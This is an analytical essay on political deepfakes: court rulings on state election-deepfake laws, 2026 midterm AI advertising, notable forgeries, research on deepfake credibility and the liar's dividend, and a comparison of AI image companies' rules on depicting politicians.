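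Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in October 2024. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff. The law singled out speech about elections and punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the robocall that imitated President Biden. But he thought the state could have relied on fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation, or banned a narrower set of falsehoods, such as lies about when and where to vote.

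California argued that parody was safe from the law because it doesn't look authentic. Judge Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, but he still protected the videos. He also rejected the compulsory label, which he said "would kill the joke". He found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

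California appealed in September 2025, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the case as open. According to the institute's summary, the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief defends Mendez's ruling on the companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deceptive election content that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, and, as Legal Newsline noted, did not decide the free-speech arguments.

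Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. Kohls and Franson both challenged it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal appeals court held that Kohls had no standing, or right to sue, because his labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the law (Colloton, 2026). The label told viewers not to take the statements as fact. Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person might have believed the unlabelled version she shared. On this reading, sharing a lawful parody without its label could arguably be a crime.

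The court still refused to block the law, because Franson had waited sixteen months to challenge a statute she had voted for. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Schulman and colleagues objected that the statute has no exception for labels and depends only on how realistic a video is, and that "PARODY" appeared in the title on YouTube's page but not in the video. The second point is a good one, since a viewer watching in full screen would not see the title. The appeals court declined to rehear the case. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X.

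That challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, has also produced no ruling on free speech. The trial judge paused X's constitutional claims during the Kohls appeal, according to *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (internetcases, 2025). In December 2025 she dismissed X's Section 230 claim (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*) because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X amended its case, and the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the new version on similar grounds (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

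The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on social media, challenged a Hawaii law, Act 191. O'Brien wanted to share AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with messages such as "Satire and parody require labels". The state argued that the law didn't apply because a reasonable viewer would never believe satire. The judge answered that readers had mistaken Babylon Bee stories for news, and that O'Brien's images looked remarkably like Green (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

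The rest of the ruling's reasoning is similar to that of the California ruling. An expert for Hawaii testified that realistic political fakes stay in people's minds and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces their spread. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes would help, but said it would cost more than a ban. The judge held that saving money doesn't justify restricting speech. Act 191 was also far too broad, since the state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message to one person. On 30 January 2026, three days before the act was due to take effect for that year's elections, the judge permanently barred the state's enforcement officials from applying it.

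Other laws remain in force. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, counted 31 states with election-deepfake laws on the day of the midterms. They pointed to a narrower law in Texas, which covers only fabricated videos made with intent to deceive and distributed within 30 days of an election. It is still in force, but nobody has challenged it the way Kohls challenged California's. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana, Susan Watters, ruled for a political committee accused of breaking the state's new deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

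Judges have protected realistic parody even when some viewers believe it. But they have not ruled that states must allow every realistic fake of a politician, and both Mendez and the Hawaii judge accepted that some deepfakes are fraud or defamation.

### Should tools permit mockery by default?

People who want tools to permit political mockery by default can point out that parody needs to resemble its target. The Hawaii plaintiffs argued that it draws its power from "proximity to the original", and a parody of Keller doesn't work well if it looks nothing like Keller. Anyone who decides which jokes are too deceptive will also hear mostly from the people the jokes hurt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii observed that no candidate sues over a fake that wins them votes, and a company that relied on complaints from politicians would get a similarly one-sided view. Well-funded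 campaigns can hire actors and animators, so refusals by cheap tools mainly affect citizens with no budget.

Mockery also prompts replies, which often work. When Cuomo released his AI advertisement, his opponent Zohran Mamdani turned it to his advantage without needing a rule against synthetic video. He asked whether a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one, and CJR printed the line alongside its account of the advertisement.

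The case against realistic fakes is that a forger can claim satire as easily as a comedian can, and often does so only after somebody objects. The White House called its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong a meme, although nothing in the picture showed that her tears were fake. Even when the maker did intend satire, people who see a shared copy may not know that. If only one in a hundred views of the Harris video had left someone believing it, that would still be a million views. Anika Collier Navaroli, a journalism professor who used to work in content moderation, told CJR that even openly artificial campaign videos make the technique seem normal, which will matter when someone uses it maliciously.

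Mockery deserves the benefit of the doubt, but a claim of satire shouldn't excuse a realistic fake. The tool should consider whether viewers can tell that the depiction is a joke, which doesn't depend on the maker's motive. If a user asks for a picture of Keller on the sinking ship, the tool should draw it without asking why. If a user asks for a plain, realistic clip of Keller promising to close a hospital and adds that it's for a comedy account, the tool should treat the request as it would without the explanation.

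The Harris video falls between these two. Most of its script is obviously a joke, but a few sentences would pass as real if someone clipped them from the video. A good solution would be to keep the script and use a voice that is audibly an impression. Comedians have mocked politicians this way for decades, and listeners usually know they are hearing a comedian. Kohls could keep every insult, but the video would lose some of its effect because part of the joke was how closely the voice matched Harris's.

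### Why companies may refuse what states may not ban

The First Amendment restricts governments, so Mendez could stop California from punishing Kohls, but his rulings would not require a voice-cloning company to make Kohls's next video. Similarly, a print shop can refuse a rude leaflet that the police could not confiscate. In *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, aiforlawyers goes further, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case, to argue that governments can rarely override a platform's choices about content. *Moody* concerned social media feeds, so it is less certain how far its reasoning covers an image tool that declines a request.

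A company that has the right to refuse requests still has to decide which ones to refuse. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects many deliberate lies from punishment, but that doesn't make it a good idea to help people tell them. A tool that refused only what a state may constitutionally ban would still produce realistic forgeries.

The judges' reasons for distrusting censorship apply in part to companies. Officials have an obvious interest in silencing their critics. Companies usually have a weaker one, though they want to please regulators and win government contracts. A refusal also does less damage than a prosecution because the user can go elsewhere, but that option helps less when a few services make most of the pictures and all of them refuse the same jokes.

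Companies also have options that a state lacks. A state that objects to a realistic parody can punish it, leave it alone or require a label, which may ruin the joke. A company's tool is used before the parody exists, so it can offer to make the scene more absurd, draw Keller as a cartoon or change the voice.

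## Deceptive depiction: its legal definitions and its measured effects

Laws against deceptive depiction draw on six elements: an identifiable person, a realistic form, false words or acts, a likelihood that people will believe something false, relevance to a vote, and intent to deceive. The recording in which a clone of Keller's voice promises to close a hospital has all six if the person who posts it wants to mislead voters.

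A recording that lacks one of these elements is usually less serious. If the clone reads a promise that Keller made at another event, the recording is fake but voters learn something true. If it has her say that she prefers cats to dogs, people may believe it but vote as they would have anyway. Lack of intent is an exception, because a clip that a student made for a class does as much damage as a forger's once a stranger posts it. Courts need evidence of intent to punish people fairly, but a tool can seldom detect a user's motive.

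### Which elements the laws require

More than 30 US states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. The most common kind allows a campaign to publish a deepfake only if it is clearly labeled. Texas and Minnesota make some deepfakes a crime. The federal Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), which senators from both parties introduced in March 2025, would let candidates sue over deepfakes that depict them. Brazil's electoral court and South Korea's parliament have adopted broader bans.

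| Rule | Person depicted | Form | Likely false belief | Link to a vote | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Election Code, section 255.004 | Any real person | Video only | No separate test | Published within 30 days of an election | To deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result |
| Minnesota Statutes, section 609.771 | Anyone who has not consented | Video, sound or image | A reasonable person would believe it | Set periods before conventions and elections | To hurt a candidate or influence the result |
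| S. 1213 (not law) | A candidate for federal office | AI-made image, sound or video | A reasonable person would believe it, or get a fundamentally different impression from the original | No time limit | To influence an election or raise money |
| Brazil, 2024 electoral court resolution | Living, dead or fictitious | Synthetic sound or video | Not required | Helps or harms a candidacy | To help or harm a candidacy |
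| South Korea, Public Official Election Act, article 82-8 | Nobody in particular | AI-made sound, image or video that is hard to tell from reality | Not required | Campaigning in the last 90 days | To campaign |

Texas passed its law in 2019, when people worried mainly about face-swapped video. The law doesn't cover photographs or sound, so it wouldn't have applied to the robocall that imitated President Biden. Minnesota's law covers video, photographs and sound, but it applies only to fakes that depend on technical means, so human impressionists are exempt.

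S. 1213 has the most careful test of belief. Its test is what a reasonable person would think after considering both the quality of the material and the channel that carried it. A viewer scrolling on a phone has less chance to notice a flaw than one watching television, and the bill would let a court take that into account. The bill exempts satire and parody. Congress has not passed it, and in September *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) described federal legislation as essentially nonexistent.

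The Brazilian and South Korean rules apply even if no one is fooled. In 2022 the South Korean presidential candidate Yoon Suk-yeol campaigned with an openly artificial double of himself, "AI Yoon". The law that followed would forbid a realistic double in the last 90 days of a campaign, even with a label, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. Brazil's ban applies even if the person depicted has given permission, and a candidate who breaks it can lose the office. Officials can enforce such bans quickly because they don't have to work out what voters would have believed. But the bans also prohibit honest uses, and American courts would probably reject them, given how those courts have treated narrower state laws.

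Image and voice tools should therefore borrow the test in Minnesota's law and S. 1213, which depends on what a reasonable person would believe. The time limits are less useful to them, because a tool that made a forgery of Keller 31 days before an election could not control when someone posted it.

### How many AI-made advertisements ran in 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University. It published its first figures in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated them in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the October figures in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

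| Date of count | Ads found | Spending on them | Ads that did not disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited Poynter's final total of $187 million. The Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. These ads still accounted for less than 2 per cent of all campaign advertising spending, which the tracking firm AdImpact put at more than $10 billion.

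Part of the apparent fall in disclosure during the year probably comes from how the researchers searched. In May their coders had only just started reviewing the ads, so the list depended heavily on press reports and on ads with a disclaimer. Later counts relied more on ads the coders spotted themselves. Every count also misses unlabelled ads in which nobody can see the AI, so the true share of undisclosed ads is likely to be above 70 per cent.

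Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81 per cent of the ads in the October count and 88 per cent of the spending. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks Democrats held back because their voters distrust AI and want it regulated.

Many of the ads did not deceive anyone about a politician. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) summarises a New York Times analysis, which found that nearly half of the ads showed artificial versions of real politicians. These ranged from harmless to seriously misleading. Rahmanan's *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (2026) describes an Ohio ad in which an artificial Sherrod Brown turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake. In Oklahoma, a group spent more than $200,000 on an unlabelled television ad that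 showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, in an image that a viewer could easily mistake for an old photograph.

Fakes of politicians speaking are harder to classify. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down, and that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram" (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Instagram line sounds like a joke, but a senator might well announce a vote, and someone could cut the video off right after that announcement.

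States have struggled to enforce their disclosure rules in time. Oregon's Secretary of State began investigating Republican congressional candidate Jonathan Lockwood's AI videos as a possible breach of a two-year-old law, but he had lost his primary by the time OPB (2026) reported on the case in July. In New York, Democrats complained about an unlabelled ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, who replied that it was satire. Political consultants are lobbying for a federal rule that would override the state laws and require labels only on "deceptive" AI content. A campaign's duty to label an ad would then depend on how the law defined deception.

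### Ken Paxton's advertisement against James Talarico

The most widely discussed ad of the year came from the Texas Senate race. In early September the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate and state attorney general, released a video of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. As Dale Leal (2026) describes it in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, a lifelike Talarico sits at a desk and seems to be rewriting the Book of Genesis. "In the beginning," he says, "God was nonbinary." In his version, God then creates six genders. Talarico starts out writing with a pen and ends up drawing his own face, with a crown, in crayon on an open Bible. Twenty seconds in, a notice at the bottom of the screen discloses that AI generated some of the video.

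The script drew on Talarico's public remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex. But Walker found that the ad combined separate statements, changed some of the wording and left out context. Talarico responded that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race", and pointed out that he had tried to ban such deepfakes through legislation.

The ad clearly shows an identifiable person, looks realistic and is relevant to a vote. Whether it creates a false belief depends on which belief. Few viewers would think that a Senate candidate had himself filmed defacing a Bible, but many more could think that he had spoken those exact sentences, because the absurd setting doesn't indicate whether the words are real. A viewer who had heard about his actual remarks might be especially likely to believe the altered ones.

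The words in the video seem to come from Talarico himself, whereas a narrator's paraphrase is obviously the opponent's version. This difference weakens but doesn't eliminate a defense Paxton's supporters could offer, that politicians have always paraphrased their opponents unfairly and that a narrator reading the same script would break no rule. Forensics expert Hany Farid made a similar point about an earlier video in which a fake Talarico read out tweets. He told KEYT that even if the tweets were real, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. Farid also missed that video's small, faint label the first time he watched it.

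Texas's law would have been hard to use against the ad. The ad came out about eight weeks before the election, outside the law's 30-day window. If the campaign republished it in October, a prosecutor would still have had to prove an intent to deceive despite the on-screen notice.

Talarico, who won the seat, made the ad part of his own campaign. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes a reply in which Talarico walks through a warehouse of televisions playing the Republican attacks and denies them one at a time. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI".

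A tool asked to make Paxton's ad could have helped with most of it by showing Talarico's actual remarks on screen, with their dates, next to a cartoon of him with the crayons. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes without embellishment.

### Catherine Connolly's fake withdrawal

A much plainer forgery appeared in Ireland in October 2025, three days before the presidential election. It looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, Catherine Connolly, the left-wing independent leading the polls, told supporters she was withdrawing "with great regret". Artificial versions of two well-known RTÉ journalists, Sharon Ní Bheoláin and Paul Cunningham, confirmed her withdrawal and reported that Friday's vote would not go ahead.

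The story was more plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, so Irish voters had just watched a similar bulletin. Facebook users shared the video almost 30,000 times before Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it. Connolly said she was still a candidate and called the video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters and undermine our democracy". She won with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes.

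The Connolly video fully meets the elements that the Paxton ad meets only in part. She never said the words, and nothing in the scene was impossible. The only hint that it was fake was the name of the account that posted it, "RTÉ News AI", which could be read as a broadcaster's experiment as easily as a warning. A voter who believed the video had an obvious reason not to vote, and a correction on Saturday would have come too late. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason to ask a tool for a realistic clip of a candidate withdrawing.

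It also relied on the authority of people who weren't running for office. S. 1213 protects only candidates, so it would not cover a version in which only the newsreader announced the withdrawal. A tool that checked requests only for politicians' names would miss that version too.

Connolly won by a large enough margin to show that the video didn't decide the result, but the video may still have had an effect. Nobody measured how many people believed it or how many of them stayed at home.

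### Forged evidence about voting

Some election forgeries show no politician. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. A week later another seemed to show a Haitian immigrant boasting of voting more than once in Georgia. US intelligence agencies attributed both to Russian influence operations. The videos used staged scenes, which an image-to-video model could now produce from a one-sentence prompt.

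These forgeries mislead people about the vote count rather than about a candidate. Voters who believe them may reject a fair result or decide that voting is pointless, and a candidate can't refute the forgeries by denying having said something. Election officials can refute them, but they have to know that the video exists and then check it against real ballots.

Most of the laws in the table would not cover such a video. An AI-generated poll worker is not a real person, so the Texas law doesn't apply, and S. 1213 wouldn't either. California's AB 2839, most of which a federal judge blocked, was broader. It covered false portrayals of ballots, voting machines and polling places if they were likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

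The Biden robocall belonged to both types. It cloned a politician's voice, but the harm came from its false message that people should save their votes for November. A filter for famous faces and voices could have caught the clone, but it would miss a picture of an unknown poll worker tipping Keller's ballots into a bin. To handle that request, a tool has to assess what the picture would seem to prove.

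### Do deepfakes deceive people more than text does?

The best direct test found that a deepfake video was about as convincing as forged audio or text, although laws about deepfakes assume that forged video is more convincing than a forged quotation. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) gave about 5,700 Americans a news feed that could include an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Some saw a deepfake video, while others heard a recording or read a headline. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal had happened, about the same share as for the recording and the text.

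That result suggests that forgers have little need for anything more elaborate than a made-up headline, which can convince nearly half its readers. But the researchers made their deepfakes several years before the current generation of tools, so the finding may understate how convincing deepfakes can now be.

Earlier experiments found smaller or narrower effects. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Trump. About one in six believed that Obama had said it, and about a third were unsure. This uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media, which may matter more than the few who were fooled. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber and colleagues tested 278 Dutch participants with a deepfake of a Christian Democrat leader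 joking about the crucifixion. People who saw it thought worse of him but no worse of his party.

Believing that an event happened is also different from being persuaded by it. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021), in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, randomly assigned 7,609 Americans to watch clips, read transcripts of them or do neither. The clips were genuine persuasive messages, so the study did not test fakes. People who watched a clip were more likely than those who read the transcript to believe that the events in it had happened, but their attitudes changed only slightly more.

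Warnings may not undo the effect of a fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed fewer than 700 people, across three experiments, a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who read and believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The person on screen was a stranger, and voters may be harder to influence about a politician they already know. But the finding makes Paxton's 20-second notice look like a weak remedy. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor similarly told Walker that viewers can keep their negative feelings about a public figure even when they recognise that an ad is synthetic.

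None of these experiments compared AI with ordinary editing, such as slowing a video down or cutting a sentence in half. PolitiFact found that many of the viral fakes of 2024 used such edits.

### Was 2026 more dangerous than 2024?

People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to 2024, when the fakes that circulated had limited impact (The American Prospect, 2026) and many had extra fingers or other obvious errors. A more general argument is that AI makes a lie cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and most false posts never find an audience.

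By 2026 both of those protections had weakened. Extra fingers had mostly disappeared from AI-generated images, and more than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they weren't confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). Campaigns had no trouble with distribution because they had the money to put synthetic versions of their opponents on television. Many operatives had avoided AI in 2024 because they feared a public backlash, but by 2026 many were using it openly.

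Yet the 2026 results don't suggest that the ads worked. Republicans paid for most of them and lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Election results are poor evidence of whether the ads worked. Without them, Talarico might have won by more, or by less, because the ads gave him something to campaign against. A party can also lose everywhere for reasons unrelated to its advertising. Measuring the ads' effect would take an experiment, such as showing them in some randomly chosen districts, withholding them in others, and comparing the votes. The quiet of 2024 is also weak evidence, because researchers could study only the fakes that somebody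 had noticed. Spending totals show what campaigns hoped the ads would do, but nobody has yet measured how many votes they changed.

This uncertainty matters less to a company than to a legislature. A company has enough reason to refuse to forge Keller's promise about the hospital if the recording would probably mislead people and would give them nothing an honest version could not.

### The liar's dividend

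Realistic fakes also make it easier for politicians to deny genuine recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's AI and law initiative, told Walker that he worries about this more than about people being duped.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants either read a report or watched a video about real scandals involving politicians, then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. When participants had read about the scandal, a false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician, even among people who supported the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying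 silent. The same claim had little effect when participants had watched a video.

Video therefore seems to have protected the public against this kind of lie, at least when the researchers ran the study. But people probably trusted the videos because they thought video was hard to fake, and they have since had good reason to doubt that. The finding that denial fails against video may already be out of date, so the experiment is worth repeating.

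Other evidence suggests that people are willing to disbelieve real footage. When Barari, Lucas and Munger asked participants to sort genuine political videos from deepfakes, party loyalty strongly affected whether they accepted the real videos but had little effect on how well they spotted the fakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people identify them and made people more likely to reject authentic political videos. Ridout sees a risk of voters deciding "I don't know what to believe anymore" and ignoring all of it.

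Politicians have noticed that they can dismiss real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window. His staff had already indicated that the video was real and showed maintenance work. Trump said it was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

If Keller's campaign did the same with the photograph of her half-empty hall, the photographer might need the original file, the recording of the speech and a few witnesses to prove the seats were empty.

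## What the companies' published rules allow and forbid

People who use a commercial image or video tool agree to its maker's written rules. The rules relevant to politicians are usually part of a general policy that also covers topics like phishing and self-harm, so users have to work out how those rules apply to a picture of a candidate.

Several companies updated their rules in 2026. Runway, which makes video generators, has a *Usage Policy* (2026) dated 6 March, and Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) are dated 15 May. The rules for xAI's chatbot, Grok, are in the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August and was issued under the company's new name, SpaceXSI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, but its most detailed rules on pictures of real people are on an older page, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025),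 dated 22 July. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is dated 17 December.

The remaining documents have no fixed date. They are Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, Meta's help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, and Microsoft's content policy and *Frequently asked questions* page for Bing Image Creator.

In the table, "not addressed" means the company has no specific rule on the point in these documents. A general ban on deception or harassment may still apply.

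| Company and date | May users depict a named politician? | May they edit an uploaded photograph of one? | Is satire excepted? | Is campaign material allowed? | Is consent required? | Can a person opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 and July 2025 | Often, from a text prompt | Only with explicit consent (2025 page) | No | Not at scale | Yes, if the result "could confuse authenticity" | Yes, public figures can, by form |
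| Google, December 2024 | Not addressed, but no deceptive impersonation | Not addressed | Perhaps, as "artistic" | Not addressed | Not in the policy | Not addressed |
| xAI (SpaceXSI), August 2026 | Yes, unless deceptive, defamatory or in a "false light" | Same, and no sexual edits | No | Not addressed | No general rule | Not addressed |
| Meta, undated | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Not addressed | Yes, to use a likeness that someone has registered | Yes, for a registered likeness |
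| Midjourney, undated | Yes, unless offensive or harmful | Yes, unless deceptive or harmful | No | No | No general rule | Not addressed |
| Adobe, May 2026 | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Not addressed | Only where privacy or publicity rights require it | Not addressed |
| Microsoft, undated | Not addressed, but no demeaning images | Only with consent | No | Not addressed | Yes, for uploads | Not addressed |
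| Runway, March 2026 | Probably only with permission | Only with permission | No | Not addressed | Yes | Not addressed |

### Bans on misleading and insulting pictures

Nearly all of these companies ban misleading content, but none defines "misleading". Their wording differs enough that it would change the answer to an ordinary request. Google bans impersonation only when the user does it "in order to deceive". Microsoft's ban requires both an intention to deceive and likely harm to the public interest, and gives election integrity as an example. Adobe considers whether the content could lead to real-world harm, while OpenAI considers whether a likeness could confuse people about what is authentic.

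Suppose a student wants a realistic clip of Keller's hospital promise for a class on misinformation. The student doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so Google's wording would allow the clip, while OpenAI's would forbid it without Keller's consent. OpenAI's wording is more useful for a tool because it doesn't depend on the user's motive.

Google also bans impersonation only when there is no "explicit disclosure", but does not explain whether a notice like the one in Ken Paxton's advertisement would be enough. None of the companies specifies how much retouching is too much, so a user could not tell from the eight sets of rules whether a portrait that makes Keller look fifteen years younger counts as misleading.

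The rules against insults restrict satire more than the rules against deception do. Google bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others". Microsoft bans insults and "degrading or demeaning images" of individuals, and Midjourney bans "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". A picture of Keller giving her speech on a sinking ship deceives nobody, but it is an insult. Read literally, all three companies' rules forbid it, even though it is one of the mildest kinds of political cartoon.

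Only Google has an exception that might permit the cartoon. It may allow otherwise forbidden content for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. When Google announced the exception in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it also mentioned journalistic uses, but the policy doesn't list them. 9to5Google noted at the time that the company gave no further detail. A cartoonist therefore can't know in advance whether the exception applies.

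Companies should drop these rules for politicians, except the bans on threats and sexual images. Insulting a senator is ordinary political speech, and a ban on insults could lead a tool that errs toward refusal to reject nearly any good joke about a politician.

### What a consent rule misses

Runway's rule is the simplest. Users may not use an image, video or recording of another person without permission. Hardly any politician would permit a hostile parody, so this forbids most satire based on real footage. It is less clear whether the rule covers a picture that the model draws from a name alone, since the user has supplied no image.

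Consent is also a poor test of whether an edit is honest. A local newspaper would need Keller's consent to brighten its own photograph of her. Her campaign would already have that consent, so it could fill the empty seats without breaking the rule. To stop the campaign, Runway would have to rely on its separate ban on deliberately misleading people.

Companies also have trouble checking consent. Microsoft allows uploads of people only with their agreement, but promises not to identify any face in an uploaded picture. That promise protects privacy, but it means Microsoft has to take the user's word that the person shown has agreed. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* described a broader rule for Bing Video Creator, which accepted no realistic faces. A program can enforce that rule without identifying anyone, but the rule blocks family videos as well as fake videos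 of politicians.

Meta has the most elaborate permission system of the eight. Users register their own face, and optionally their voice, and choose who may put them in pictures and videos: only themselves, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. Meta notifies people when someone uses their likeness and lets them delete the result, including drafts that the maker never posted. Its terms for personal AI images forbid users to supply photographs that show anyone else. But these settings apply only to registered likenesses, and Meta's help page has no rule for a user who types a senator's name. Meta AI usually fulfilled requests of that kind in the Tow Center's test.

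People can complain to Google if someone has used the Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without explicit consent. They must be adults in a region where Google can verify a selfie, and must sign in with a personal account, so a senator's staff couldn't file the complaint from a work account. A complaint may also come too late to help when a forgery is posted just before a vote, as the Connolly video was.

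### Rules that users can't see

A company can change what its tool does without changing its published policy. Google's policy still has the date and wording it had in December 2024, but CJR reported that Gemini began drawing realistic pictures of politicians in October 2025.

Midjourney's guidelines don't mention its 2024 block on Trump and Biden either. They warn that the absence of an automatic block "does not necessarily mean" that a request is allowed, so users can't learn the rule by trial and error. Other companies restrict such testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", which seems broad enough to cover the Tow Center's protest pictures, and SpaceXSI bans adversarial prompting by anyone outside its official red team. Companies have good reasons to discourage people from looking for loopholes, but reporters and researchers need to be able to find out which politicians a tool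 will draw.

### How OpenAI's position changed

Before the 2024 election, OpenAI blocked pictures of public figures. It also barred people from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its tools could be, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*.

**Public figures.** In March 2025, OpenAI replaced its block on adult public figures with an opt-out form. The form suits famous politicians best. Jang described it as open to anyone "who can be depicted by our models", which may leave out a little-known candidate like Keller. OpenAI's 2025 page mentions the form only for pictures made from text. It is also unclear how many politicians know about the form. Two weeks after the launch, UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, observed that Australia's politicians seemed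 either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

By July 2025, OpenAI's written rules barred users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but often let them generate images of public figures from a text prompt. Taken literally, the rules allowed a user to invent a scene of a president at a protest, but not to correct the colour in a real photograph of a president without the president's consent.

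In October 2025 OpenAI merged its rules into one set for all its products, and the current version no longer has the flat ban on edits. It forbids using someone's likeness, including a "photorealistic image or voice", without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Under this rule a user can brighten the photograph of Keller or put her on the sinking ship, but can't make her appear to promise to close a hospital. Of the eight companies' rules, this one comes closest to judging an edit by what a reasonable person would believe. But almost any realistic picture "could" confuse somebody, so a strict reviewer might refuse many edits. The rule also doesn't apply when the person consents, so OpenAI, like Runway, would have to rely on a more general ban on deceit to stop Keller's campaign from filling the seats.

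OpenAI set much stricter rules for Sora, its video app, in autumn 2025. It told CJR that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. People opted in by recording their own face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character", and decided who could use it. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the app tried to block all other depictions of public figures. People who opted in could see every video made with their character, including other users' drafts, and could delete those videos or withdraw access. They could also turn on stricter limits that kept them out of embarrassing situations.

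As written, this rule protected politicians well, but it also let them block mockery. A senator could keep the flattering clips and delete the rest. The protection was also imperfect in practice. The detection company Reality Defender told CJR that it had made deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release.

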